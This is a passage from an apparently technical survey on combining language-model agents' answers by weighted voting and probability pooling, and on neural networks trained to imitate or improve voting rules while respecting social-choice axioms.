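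Agents' accuracies can be estimated from how often they agree, without knowing any correct answers. Two agents with accuracies pᵢ and pⱼ agree on a yes-or-no question if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability cᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ). If qᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, then 2cᵢⱼ − 1 = qᵢqⱼ. In the example, the first agent agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and the others agree with each other 52% of the time. Therefore q₁q₂ = q₁q₃ = 0.16 and q₂q₃ = 0.04, which gives q₁² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64. So q₁ is 0.8 and p₁ is 0.9.

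This calculation has two weaknesses even if the errors are independent. The solution q₁ = −0.8 fits equally well, so one must assume that the agents are mostly right rather than mostly wrong. The weaker agents also agree only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance, and measuring that difference well takes thousands of questions.

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, use a more general method called expectation maximisation. The program starts with a guess at each agent's accuracy and uses it to calculate the probability of each candidate answer to every question. It then resets each agent's accuracy to the average probability of the answers that agent gave, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. It keeps every accuracy between 0.02 and 0.98 to avoid infinite weights. Rozza and colleagues also prove that with three or more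 fixed options, agreement patterns identify the accuracies without assuming that agents do better than chance. The proof requires that at least three agents differ from chance and that their errors are independent.

In a test with nine small language models and 1,560 questions, the group answered 76.9% correctly, two points more than its best member. Weights fitted to labelled answers did not do significantly better. Averaging the models' answer distributions equally was 5.5 points less accurate than using the method's weights, and so less accurate than the best member alone.

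A single weight per agent is not enough when some agents are better at recognising one answer than the other. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes each judge by two numbers, the probability of voting yes when yes is true and the probability of voting no when no is true. If these are 0.9 and 0.6, a yes vote adds log(0.9/0.4) = 0.81 to the score for yes, but a no vote subtracts log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79. In simulations with six independent judges, weights learned this way beat equal votes whenever the judges differed in quality.

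### Updating weights after each answer

A group that learns the correct answer after each decision can use it to adjust its agents' weights. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published the standard method, the weighted majority algorithm, in 1989. Every agent starts with a weight of 1, and the group answers each yes-or-no question by weighted majority. Once the correct answer is known, the algorithm reduces the weight of every agent that was wrong, multiplying it by a fixed factor β between 0 and 1, such as 1/2.

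Suppose three agents each start with a weight of 1, and the second and third are both wrong on the first two questions. With β = 1/2, their weights fall to 0.5 and then to 0.25. The first agent's weight is still 1, more than the other two combined, so it now decides alone. If it is then wrong twice while the others are right, all three weights equal 0.25 and the group is back to simple majority.

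The algorithm comes with a guarantee that requires neither independent errors nor stable accuracies. If the best of N agents makes m mistakes, the group makes at most

M ≤ (m log(1/β) + log N) / log(2/(1 + β))

The proof compares the total weight with the best agent's weight. Whenever the group is wrong, agents with at least half of the total weight voted wrong, so the total shrinks to at most (1 + β)/2 of its previous size. After M group mistakes, the total is at most N((1 + β)/2)ᴹ. It is also at least the best agent's weight, βᵐ, and solving for M gives the bound. With β = 1/2 and ten agents, the best of which makes 20 mistakes, the group makes at most 56.

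This is a worst-case limit, and the group may do much better. However, no deterministic rule can guarantee fewer than twice the best agent's mistakes. Suppose one agent always answers yes, another always answers no, and the truth is always the opposite of the group's answer. The group is then wrong every time, while one of the agents is wrong at most half the time. Following one agent chosen at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, improves the guarantee. In the same example, the expected number of mistakes is at most about 32.

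Log-odds weights can make a group more accurate than any of its members, but only if the assumptions hold. The weighted majority algorithm limits how far the group can fall behind its best member, even if those assumptions fail.

### Optimal Weight and Inverse Surprising Popularity

Ai and colleagues developed two algorithms for combining language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One of them, Optimal Weight (OW), shuffles the options, collects the models' answers, adds up the log-odds weights of the models that chose each option and returns the option with the highest total. Shuffling makes every label equally likely to be correct and spreads each model's errors evenly over the wrong labels. OW is then the most accurate possible rule if the models err independently, their accuracies are known and the order of the options does not affect their answers. The last assumption fails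 for weaker models. On one task, GPT-3.5 chose option A 76% of the time, and a small Qwen model chose it 21% of the time.

Inverse Surprising Popularity (ISP) does without accuracies. It works as follows:

1. Shuffle the options, as in OW.
2. From the models' answers to many questions, estimate how likely model i is to give each answer when model j gives each answer.
3. On a given question, count the votes for each option.
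4. Calculate how many votes each option would be expected to get if the other models had answered differently. For each model i, this means averaging its probability of choosing the option over every other model j and every answer that j did not give.
5. Subtract the expected votes from the actual votes and return the option with the largest difference.

ISP modifies an older method, surprising popularity, which calculates the expected votes from the answers the others actually gave. The older method suits crowds in which a minority knows something the majority does not.

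With two options, ISP becomes a weighted majority vote in which each model's weight is its average rate of agreement with the others. Surprising popularity uses the average rate of disagreement instead. In an example from Ai and colleagues, two perfect agents vote yes and two random guessers happen to vote no. Each perfect agent always agrees with the other and agrees with each guesser half the time, so its average agreement rate is 0.67. Each guesser's average is 0.50. ISP therefore correctly chooses yes by 1.33 to 1.00, while surprising popularity chooses no by 1.00 to 0.67.

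These weights are never very unequal. With three agents and two options, one agent's average agreement cannot exceed the sum of the other two's, so ISP always returns the majority's answer. With four agents, ISP changes the outcome only when they split two against two. In the example with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the ISP weights are 0.58, 0.55 and 0.55, and the group's accuracy remains 79.2%.

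Ai and colleagues prove that the correct answer's expected margin is largest under ISP, smaller under majority voting, and smallest under surprising popularity. But a larger margin doesn't always mean more correct decisions. With three agents and two options, ISP has a larger margin than majority voting but makes the same decisions.

Two further versions estimate accuracies and then apply OW. OW-L fits accuracies to the observed agreement rates, much as in the calculation above, and with enough data it would give the 90% solution in the example. OW-I treats ISP's answers as if they were correct. In the example it would estimate accuracies of 0.82, 0.76 and 0.76, which again lead to majority rule. Ai and colleagues expect the two versions to converge as the numbers of agents and questions grow, but a group of three can be too small for that.

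In experiments with four models from 2024, including GPT-4o, the two versions scored the same to two decimal places. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Majority | ISP | OW-L and OW-I | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (which of two replies is better) | 72.2 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, four options) | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| ARMMAN (whether a mother will listen to a health message) | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

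OW-L beat majority voting in 47 of 48 cases (16 combinations of strong and weak models on each of the three tests), sometimes by more than ten points. Weights matter most when some members are weak. The MMLU result does not fit the theory, because a group with correct weights and independent errors could not be less accurate than its best member.

### When models make the same mistakes

On about one in eight of the MMLU questions, at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. Shuffling the options changes the label of a tempting wrong answer, but the models still choose that same answer.

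Larger groups have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper treats as evidence that the group "knows" the answers. This is weak evidence, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

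The effective sample size expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. If N equally weighted votes have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 among repeated answers from the same model. At 0.53, ten answers are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 1.9. Different models can be nearly as redundant. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine language-model judges was equivalent to two independent votes.

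The log-odds formula counts shared evidence once for each agent that has it. Suppose the six agents of accuracy 0.6 in the earlier example are copies that always give the same answer. Their combined weight is still 2.43, so they always outvote the agent of accuracy 0.9, and the group's accuracy falls from the predicted 90.1% to 60%. Together, the six votes should have the weight of a single vote, 0.41.

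Learning weights from agreement can make matters worse, because models that share errors look reliable. If the two weaker agents in the group of three are copies, they agree with each other 100% of the time and with the best agent 58% of the time. The calculation that previously recovered the true accuracies now gives an accuracy of 100% for the copies and 58% for the best agent.

Some correlations don't cause this damage. Models also tend to be right together on easy questions and wrong together on hard ones, but Ai and colleagues show that fixed weights remain optimal if a question's difficulty scales every model's log-odds by the same factor. Their model assumes that agents do no worse than guessing even on the hardest questions, so it does not cover questions that mislead them, where more votes make the wrong answer more certain.

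One remedy is to model the dependence directly. The Ising model in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation* includes links between judges, so that agreement between two similar judges can count for less. Rozza and colleagues also tried adding a "lure", a wrong answer that a whole group of models tend to choose, but kept the version that assumes independence as their default.

### What a vote discards

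Even ideal weights cannot recover information that the agents' votes leave out. Suppose two agents consider yes 60% likely and a third considers it 5% likely. Yes wins a simple vote two to one. But if the three opinions rest on independent evidence, the odds of yes are (0.6/0.4) × (0.6/0.4) × (0.05/0.95) = 0.12, so the probability of yes is only about 11%.

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, analyse this loss using the statistician David Blackwell's 1953 theorem. A signal is a "garbling" of another if someone could produce it from the other alone, by dropping details or adding noise. Blackwell proved that a garbled signal is never more useful than the original to a rational decision-maker, whatever the decision. The outcome of a vote or a debate is a garbling of the agents' combined private information, so it cannot support better decisions than that information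 would.

The theorem only sets an upper limit. It does not show how much detail a particular vote loses, and sometimes that detail would not have changed the decision. The limit also applies to any practical alternative, because no program has access to everything the models learned in training.

In MA-PoP, Zhang and colleagues' alternative, each model answers the question five times. A second model scores how strongly each answer supports each option, and a small network, trained on a few hundred labelled examples, turns the scores into probabilities. MA-PoP averages each model's probabilities over its five answers, multiplies the averages across models and picks the option with the largest product. This is the exact Bayesian answer if the options are equally likely beforehand, the probabilities are accurate and the models' information is independent given the truth. The log-odds vote is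 the special case in which each agent reports only its favourite option and its usual accuracy.

In tests with five models of seven to nine billion parameters each, MA-PoP was the most accurate method on all six sets of questions. It beat a simple majority by 2.7 to 11.8 points, but part of this gain comes from asking each model five times. It beat the most frequent of the same 25 answers by 1.7 to 3.0 points. Each set had only 126 to 300 questions, so MA-PoP's lead on all six is better evidence than any single gap.

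The probabilities have to be well calibrated, meaning that options rated 70% likely are right about 70% of the time. Without the calibrating network, accuracy on formal logic fell from 73.7% to 63.9%. A version that learned a weight for each model from the same few hundred examples was less accurate than MA-PoP on all six tests, and less accurate than the plain count of 25 answers on three of them. With so few labels, errors in the weights can reduce accuracy more than weighting improves it.

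### Averaging probabilities

The linear pool also uses probabilities, but takes their weighted average instead of multiplying them: P(y) = w₁π₁(y) + … + wₙπₙ(y), where πᵢ(y) is agent i's probability for option y and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The average is less sensitive to extreme reports. An agent that gives an option zero probability only lowers the option's average, while in a product it would veto the option.

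Pooling probabilities can also select a compromise that no vote on first choices would produce. For example, one agent might give A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%, while another gives them 5%, 45% and 50%. B then wins with an average of 45%, although neither agent ranks it first.

The previous section described the equally weighted pool in *From Debate to Decision*. Most of the properties the paper proves, including neutrality and respect for a unanimous favourite, also hold for unequal weights. The pool is also monotonic. If an agent with weight wᵢ raises its probability for an option by δ, the pooled probability rises by wᵢδ. Large weights are therefore risky. If an agent's report is off by 0.3, the pool moves by at most 0.1 when the agent is one of three with equal weights, but by up to 0.24 when its weight is 0.8.

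Anonymity is the exception, because the proof requires equal weights. In a yes-or-no vote, weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would give the same result as simple majority, but in a linear pool even this small difference in weight can decide the outcome. If the agents consider yes 90%, 30% and 30% likely, the pooled probability is 54% and yes wins. If the first two agents swap reports, the pooled probability falls to 48% and no wins.

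Weights can differ without violating anonymity if they depend on the reports and not on who submits them. Swapping two agents' reports then also swaps their weights, so the result stays the same. *From Debate to Decision* tested one such rule, which gives more weight to agents that are more confident on the question at hand. The test pooled three models' probabilities after several rounds of debate, and the rule changed accuracy by an average of only 0.4 percentage points compared with equal weights.

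## Can a neural network learn to vote, and does it respect the principles of voting theory?

The weights in the previous section belonged to a formula that a person had chosen. A neural network can learn the formula too. With enough examples it can imitate plurality, Borda or Copeland, and it can also learn rules that nobody has written down. Whether it keeps the properties that make the known rules acceptable depends mostly on its architecture.

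### From ballots to numbers and back

A program has to encode a profile as a list of numbers before a network can process it. Hornischer and Terzopoulou use a one-hot encoding because simply numbering the options, with A as 0, B as 1 and C as 2, worked badly for them. A one-hot encoding gives each option its own position in a short list. With three options, A is 100, B is 010 and C is 001, so the ballot BCA becomes 010 001 100. The 25-agent profile from the first section takes up 25 × 9 = 225 numbers. A network for at most 55 voters and 5 options has 55 × 5 × 5 = 1,375 inputs, and smaller profiles leave the unused ones at zero.

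The network returns one number per option, and another function maps it to the range from 0 to 1. Every option above 0.5 wins, so two options above 0.5 are tied. If no option exceeds 0.5, the network has failed to pick a winner, but training makes this very rare. Other researchers make the outputs add up to 1, like probabilities, and pick the option with the highest value.

To train a network to imitate a voting rule, a program generates random profiles, computes the winners under that rule and adjusts the network's weights to bring its outputs closer to those winners. Examples are very easy to generate, so Hornischer and Terzopoulou could use three million per network.

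Accuracy is the share of test profiles on which the network picks exactly the right winning set. To measure axiom satisfaction, the program draws 400 profiles to which a given axiom applies and counts those on which the network satisfies it. (The Pareto principle, for example, applies only if all voters agree about some pair of options.) One outcome is enough to check Pareto or the election of a Condorcet winner. Anonymity and neutrality involve altered profiles, so the program also tries 50 random reorderings of the voters for anonymity and 50 random renamings of the options for neutrality. A single mismatch counts as a violation. Independence needs the most checks, with 1,024 altered profiles for each original when there are five options and one winner.

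### Imitating known rules

Early networks tended to learn Borda regardless of which voting rule they were trained on. Hornischer and Terzopoulou report an experiment by Burka and colleagues (2022) in which a network trained on plurality, with three options and seven voters, agreed with plurality on 86% of profiles and with Borda on 95%. The training sets had at most 3,000 examples, about 1% of the 6⁷ = 279,936 possible profiles, which may be too few to show that plurality counts only first places. More data weakened this tendency. When Burka and colleagues trained on profiles with a Condorcet winner, the network was closest to Borda with up to 1,000 examples and closest to Copeland with more.

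The first large study was Anil and Bao (2021), in *Learning to Elect*. They trained networks of about ten million weights on some 20 million random elections each, and built anonymity into three of the four architectures. The simplest of the three, DeepSets, computes

F(P) = g(h(b₁) + … + h(bₙ))

where b₁ to bₙ are the ballots and h and g are learned functions. The same h processes every ballot, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the rule is anonymous whatever the weights are, even before training. The other two architectures let the ballots interact before they are pooled, but also treat them as an unordered set. All three accept any number of voters. Networks trained on at most 99 voters still matched Borda in 95% to 99% of elections with 150 to 199.

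Li, Shah and Giusti (2026), in *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, went further by using a graph network, which also accepts any number of options. They also trained it against dishonest voters, which the section on manipulation covers. Matone, Abramowitz and colleagues (2024), in *DeepVoting*, kept a simple network but summarised the profile first. They counted how often each option takes each place and how many voters prefer each option to each other one, and recorded which option wins each head-to-head contest. With 11 options, each summary is a table of 11 × 11 = 121 numbers, however many voters there are.

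The table shows the percentage of the time each approach picked the same winner as the rule it was imitating. Where a study tried several architectures or summaries, the figure is for the best one.

| Rule | Anil and Bao (up to 29 options) | Li and colleagues (20 options) | Matone and colleagues (11 options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100 | 92 | 99.9 |
| Borda | 99 | 100 | 93.4 |
| Copeland | 83 | 78 | 100 |
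| Minimax | 80 | 70 | 91.3 |
| Instant runoff | not tested | 49 | 44.6 |

The columns can't be compared directly, because Li and colleagues tested on elections twice as large as any in training. Within each column, though, the results reflect how the votes were encoded. Li and colleagues enter each ballot as Borda points, so their network only has to add them up to find the Borda winner. Matone and colleagues enter a table of head-to-head results, which already comes close to identifying the Copeland winner. All the networks have difficulty with instant runoff.

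Training cannot fix some of these failures, because the network's input leaves out information the voting rule needs. Suppose three voters submit the rankings ABC, BAC and CAB, and another three submit ABC, ABC and CBA. In both groups A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by two votes to one. Under plurality, the first group has a three-way tie and the second elects A. A network that receives only the head-to-head counts has to return the same result for both groups. Matone and colleagues prove that none of their three summaries alone preserves enough information for instant runoff.

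A network can also fail when its input contains all the information it needs. The head-to-head counts determine who wins each contest, and therefore the Copeland winner, but the network trained on those counts found the Copeland winner in only 8.7% of elections, about the same as random guessing among 11 options. With just the list of contest winners, which contains less information, the network was right every time.

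Anil and Bao's networks had accuracies from 96% to 100% on real rankings of films, sushi and puzzles, which was better than on random elections. Real elections probably have clearer winners. Anil and Bao also removed tied elections from all these tests except those for one rule. This makes imitation easier than in Hornischer and Terzopoulou's experiments, where the network has to reproduce ties.

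### Rules for total and equal welfare

A network trained to imitate a voting rule can at best reproduce that rule, using more computation. The more interesting experiments in *Learning to Elect* trained networks to choose the option with the greatest welfare. Anil and Bao gave each simulated voter a numerical utility for every option. An "oracle" used these utilities to pick the best option, and the network had to predict that choice after receiving only the voters' rankings. Welfare was either utilitarian, the sum of the utilities, or egalitarian, the sum with a penalty for inequality.

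Theorists already knew the best rule for the utilitarian goal when the distribution of utilities treats all options alike. For each voter, an option gets points equal to the average utility of options in the place where that voter ranks it. With three options and voters whose utilities add up to 1, with every division equally likely, the average utilities of the first, second and third choices are 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18. The step from second to first place is twice as large as the step from third to second, whereas Borda's points are evenly spaced. In the 25-agent example, multiplying the points by 18 gives A 137, B 158 and C 155, so B wins, as it does under Borda.

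Anil and Bao's networks found the option with the greatest total utility in 67% to 69% of the elections tested, compared with 56% for Borda, 42% for plurality and 65% for the theoretically best rule for average welfare. A network can beat that rule on this measure because the rule does not maximise the chance of picking the best option. For egalitarian welfare, where no best rule was known, the networks reached 65% to 66% and Borda 58%. An ordinary network without built-in anonymity did about as well, so the gain came from the training goal rather than the architecture.

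Training a network to copy the oracle's choices penalises the second-best option as heavily as the worst. Li and colleagues instead train on expected welfare, the sum of each option's welfare multiplied by the probability the network gives it. When the network received only rankings, this produced higher welfare than copying the oracle, even though in many cases it picked the best option less often.

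### Accurate networks that break the axioms

None of these accuracy figures reveals whether the network treats voters and options alike. Hornischer and Terzopoulou's first experiment addressed this. They trained three kinds of network to imitate plurality, Borda and Copeland, with up to 77 voters and 7 options:

- a multi-layer perceptron, the standard network, which reads the ballots as one long list
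- a convolutional network, a design from image recognition, which reads the profile as a picture
- a word-embedding network, which treats each ranking as a word and is anonymous by design, because it averages over the ballots.

The three rules are always anonymous and neutral, but the networks trained to imitate them were not. The word-embedding network trained on plurality was wrong on 4.6% of profiles and violated neutrality on 19.5%. The other two networks also had large anonymity losses, usually smaller than their neutrality losses. The results were similar for four ways of generating profiles, from completely random rankings to rankings based on how near each option is to the voter on a map.

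The networks did better on other axioms. None violated the Pareto principle on the sampled profiles, and some of their errors improved on the rule they were trained to imitate. For example, plurality elected the Condorcet winner on 73.25% of the profiles that had one, while one network trained to imitate plurality did so on 79.75%.

A neutrality loss of 19.5% may be less bad than it sounds, because the neutrality test is much harder to pass than the accuracy test. A profile counts as a violation if even one of 50 renamings fails. If each renaming had an independent 0.5% chance of failing, only 0.995⁵⁰ = 78% of profiles would pass. Hornischer and Terzopoulou raise this point in a footnote and leave open whether the result is surprising.

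The network had no violations under any renaming of the options on 80.5% of profiles with one to seven options. If its errors were independent, its 4.6% error rate would leave only about half of these profiles free of violations. For seven-option profiles, the share would be below 10%. Smaller profiles are easier to pass, since one option allows no violation and two options allow only two namings. The network's mistakes must therefore be concentrated on certain profiles, plausibly those with ties or near-ties.

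The network's accuracy also means that, if all rankings are equally likely, randomly renaming the candidates improperly changes the outcome in at most 9.2% of cases. A randomly renamed profile is then another random profile, so the network is wrong on 4.6% of original profiles and 4.6% of renamed ones. Whenever it is right on both, the two outcomes match apart from the renaming, because plurality is neutral.

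The experiment shows that the network lacks a guarantee that plurality has, which is that changing the labels never changes the result. On about a fifth of profiles, a person who could choose the labels would need at most 50 attempts to change the network's result. The test doesn't record which option gains, so it doesn't show that the network consistently favours any option, or that it is unfair to some option in a fifth of its decisions.

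### More examples do not repair this

An obvious remedy is to train the network on the same election under many names, always with the matching winner, so that it might learn the principle. Hornischer and Terzopoulou tried this in two ways in their second experiment. In the first, they trained a network on ordinary profiles and then continued with renamed or reordered copies of them, while an identical network continued with the same number of new profiles. In the second, they mixed new profiles and copies in every batch, in varying proportions.

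Training on the copies worked better than stopping early, but not reliably better than training on new profiles. In the mixed batches, neutrality was almost always best when all the profiles were new. One convolutional network's accuracy was up to ten points lower after training on copies.

This result makes sense if all rankings are equally likely. Every renamed version of a profile is then as likely to turn up as the original, so ordinary training already includes renamed elections in the right proportions, and copies add no new kind of evidence. Copies are still useful when data is scarce, as it is for real elections, which nobody can generate by the million. For two of the three architectures, a training set with 10% new profiles and 90% renamed copies gave nearly the same accuracy as one with only new profiles.

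### Training on the axioms themselves

In the third experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained networks on the axioms instead of on known rules. A loss function has to change gradually as the weights change, but an axiom is either satisfied or violated, so they wrote a graded version of each axiom. In the table, f(P) is the network's output on profile P, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when the two are identical.

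| Requirement | Loss on profile P |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | The average of KL(f(P), f(P′)) over random reorderings P′ of the voters |
| Condorcet | KL between f(P) and an output of 1 for the Condorcet winner and 0 for all others; zero if there is no Condorcet winner |
| Pareto | For each pair where every voter ranks a above b, the network's output for b, all added up |
| Independence | For random pairs a and b, KL between the outputs for a and b on P and on a profile P′ that reshuffles every ballot but keeps each voter's order of a and b; all added up |
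| At least one winner | 0.5 minus the highest output, or zero if the highest output is above 0.5 |

Suppose every voter prefers A to B and the network's output for B is 0.3. That pair adds 0.3 to the Pareto loss, and training pushes the output for B down. The last row is needed because a network that never elects anyone would satisfy the Pareto principle.

Training minimises the sum of the chosen losses over random profiles, without correct answers. The losses don't include one for neutrality. Instead, for some versions of the networks, the program runs the network on all 5! = 120 renamings of the options, translates the outputs back to the original names and averages them. This makes the rule exactly neutral, because the average doesn't depend on the initial naming.

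The table gives satisfaction rates in per cent for random rankings, with at most 55 voters and 5 options. It omits the Pareto principle, which all of these rules and networks satisfied on every test profile, but the averages include it. Stable Voting is a recent designed rule that resolves majority cycles by discarding their narrowest majorities first.

| Rule or network | Condorcet | Independence | Anonymity | Neutrality | Average of all five |
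|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 80.2 | 28.5 | 100 | 100 | 81.8 |
| Borda | 95.5 | 37.2 | 100 | 100 | 86.5 |
| Copeland | 100 | 28.0 | 100 | 100 | 85.6 |
| Stable Voting | 100 | 43.0 | 100 | 100 | 88.6 |
| Perceptron | 92.5 | 39.5 | 77.8 | 75.8 | 77.1 |
| Perceptron, averaged over renamings | 95.0 | 42.2 | 89.2 | 100 | 85.3 |
| Word-embedding network | 94.2 | 41.8 | 100 | 72.5 | 81.7 |
| Word-embedding network, averaged over renamings | 96.8 | 41.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.6 |

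The best network beats Borda and comes within a point of Stable Voting, the best of the 16 known rules in the comparison. That gap is too small to mean much, because with 400 test profiles each independence figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points. When Hornischer and Terzopoulou averaged five runs, the network scored 88.5% and Stable Voting 88.1%. With the other three ways of generating profiles, Stable Voting was ahead twice and the network once, never by much more than a point.

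The averages weight the five axioms equally, though there is no particular reason to do so. Every known rule in the comparison gets full marks for anonymity, neutrality and Pareto, so the ranking of these rules depends entirely on the Condorcet and independence scores. A rule can average 87.6% and still violate independence on almost 60% of profiles.

Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect score, and longer training in a separate run showed the conflict between Condorcet and independence. The best type of network began with 97.5% on Condorcet and 46% on independence. Further training raised Condorcet to 100% and lowered independence to 38.5% and then 34.8%. Adding the independence loss at that point did not help, and independence fell to 31.8%.

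### How new is the new rule?

Hornischer and Terzopoulou describe the best network's rule as substantially different from known ones. The most similar known rule is Black's, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses Borda. The network's rule and Black's rule return different winning sets on 9% of random profiles, compared with only 4.3% for Stable Voting and Black's rule.

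The network and Black's rule choose different winning sets on 9% of profiles, mostly because one declares a tie where the other names a single winner. The network's winning set lies within that of Black's rule on 93.6% of profiles and contains it on 95.6%, and both are true on the 91% where the sets are identical. One set therefore contains the other on 93.6 + 95.6 − 91.0 = 98.2% of profiles. On the remaining 1.8%, each rule elects an option that the other rejects. The same calculation for Stable Voting and Black's rule gives 2.0%, so by this measure the network's rule differs from Black's rule about as much as Stable Voting, another known rule, does.

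In one of the real conflicts, eight voters rank five options. Borda, Copeland, Black's rule and Stable Voting all elect B, but the network elects A. Three voters rank A first and only one ranks B first, but five rank B second. The Borda totals are 21 for B and 20 for A, and the network's outputs are 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B. Both choices are defensible, but with the Borda count, the losing side can check why it lost.

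### What architecture can guarantee

The word-embedding network did best because its architecture ensured anonymity and the averaging ensured neutrality, so it had less to learn in training. Averaging alone could not ensure both for the perceptron, because covering every ordering of 55 voters would take 55! runs, about 10⁷³. When Hornischer and Terzopoulou averaged over a sample of 120 combined renamings and reorderings, the perceptron's anonymity rose only to 89.8%, and its neutrality fell from 100% to 86.8% because the sample no longer covered all the renamings.

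Averaging over renamings is practical for five options, but ten options need 3.6 million runs. A network can also be built to treat options equally. *Objective Social Choice* (2020) proposed a learned rule that ignores the order of the voters and rearranges its output in step with the options, and Li and colleagues' graph network works this way. It represents each voter and each option as a node, and links every voter to every option with the voter's score for that option. In each layer, every node updates itself by combining what arrives over its links, using learned functions that don't depend on which voter or option the node represents. Swapping voters therefore changes nothing, and renaming options only renames the output. An election with 100 voters and 20 options needs 2,000 links, whereas averaging over renamings would need 20! runs, which is more than two billion billion.

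Li and colleagues also guarantee the election of Condorcet winners by allowing only options in the Smith set to win. The Smith set is the smallest group of options that each beat every option outside the group. In the 25-agent example, the set contains only C, so the network would have to elect C whatever it had learned. If A, B and C form a majority cycle, all three are in the set and the network chooses among them.

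| Property | How to guarantee it | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Add or average over ballots, or use only counts as input | Practically none |
| Neutrality | Average over all renamings of m options | m! runs of the network |
| Anonymity and neutrality | Graph network with shared functions | One link per voter and option in each layer |
| Election of Condorcet winners | Exclude options outside the Smith set | One comparison per pair of options |
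| Monotonicity, participation, independence | No guarantee in these networks, only a loss and sampled tests | Extra computation for every profile in training |

A network with these guarantees still needs a tie-break. On the profile ABC, BCA, CAB from the first section, an anonymous and neutral network has to give each option a probability of exactly one third.

For the properties in the last row, a program has to compare outcomes that may legitimately differ. For monotonicity, Li and colleagues add a loss that grows whenever raising a voter's score for an option would reduce that option's probability. Like any loss term, it encourages the property but does not guarantee it. An and Du describe how such a term can mislead in learned auctions, where training searches for lies that would benefit a bidder and penalises them. A weak search misses some of these lies, so the auction appears more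 resistant to lying than it is.

### Repairing the no-show paradox

Participation, one of the properties that these networks can only sample, requires that no voter get a better result by abstaining. Instant runoff violates it. Suppose four voters rank the options ABC, three BCA and four CBA. B has the fewest first places and drops out, and C then beats A by 7 to 4. If two of the ABC voters abstain, A drops out instead and B beats C by 5 to 4. Those two voters prefer B to C, so they get a better result by abstaining. Theorists call this the no-show paradox.

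Matone and colleagues tried to train their networks so that no voter would gain by abstaining. They continued training networks that already imitated known rules, adding a participation loss that compares the network's output with and without each voter's ballot. The intended loss is zero if every voter does at least as well by voting, and otherwise equals the largest advantage that any voter gains by abstaining. With 44 voters, each training profile requires 44 further runs. Forty rounds of this training took about 12 hours, compared with four hours for the original 1,000 rounds.

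The table gives the losses before and after the repair for networks that received all three summaries of the profile. Rule loss is the average difference per option between the network's probabilities and the rule's.

| Rule imitated | Rule loss | Participation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.0005 → 0.0294 | 0.0713 → 0.0000 |
| Copeland | 0.0000 → 0.0051 | 0.2220 → 0.0000 |
| Instant runoff | 0.1629 → 0.1629 | 0.0000 → 0.0000 |

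The Copeland result looks the most impressive. No rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can satisfy participation once there are at least 4 options and 12 voters, so the repaired network cannot both imitate Copeland perfectly and avoid the paradox. But the paradox occurs on only roughly 4% of profiles, according to work that Matone and colleagues cite, and a network might avoid it by departing from Copeland on just a few profiles.

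A participation loss of zero can be misleading. A network that gave all 11 options the same probability on every profile would have a participation loss of exactly zero, because no ballot would make any difference, but its rule loss would be about 0.165. The instant-runoff network comes close to this, and it picks the right winner only about one time in ten. When the input was the head-to-head counts alone, the repair had a similar effect on a network that had imitated Borda well, raising its rule loss from 0.009 to 0.162.

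A more serious problem is that *DeepVoting* prints the formula for participation loss with the two outcomes reversed, so the loss is positive when voting helps the voter and zero when abstaining is at least as good. This could be a slip in the text, but some of the measurements fit the formula as printed. One network reproduced plurality with no measurable error and still had a participation loss of 0.247 before the repair. Under plurality a vote can only help the voter's favourite, so the intended loss should have been near zero. The reversed loss would be large, because with 44 voters and 11 options a single ballot often makes or breaks a tie. However, the reversed formula does not easily explain the zero losses after the repair in networks that still imitate their rules well. Until someone reruns the experiment, the repair is promising at most.

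### How often rules break axioms in practice

A designer may care more about how often a rule violates an axiom than about whether it ever can. Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2026), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, measured this for rules that elect several winners, which a group of agents might use to draw up a shortlist. Their violation rate is the number of violations divided by the number of possible violations, over 13 axioms and many thousands of profiles with 50 voters each. The profiles ranged from completely random rankings to full agreement.

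They also trained a network to keep axiom violations low. For every training profile, a program tried every possible set of winners and recorded the one that violated the fewest axioms, and the network learned to predict that set. The table gives violation rates in per cent for seven options, averaged over all numbers of winners. The Condorcet axiom requires a set whose members each beat every option outside it, if such a set exists. Dummett's condition protects minorities by requiring that if a large enough group of voters shares the same top choices, those options are among the winners.

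| Rule | All 13 axioms | Condorcet | Dummett's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total possible | 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Trained network | 1.7 | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Borda (highest totals win) | 2.1 | 12.5 | 4.4 |
| Bloc (one point for each top choice) | 3.9 | 25.4 | 8.0 |
| Single transferable vote | 4.8 | 44.2 | 0 |
| Random winners | 23.7 | 84.5 | 32.6 |

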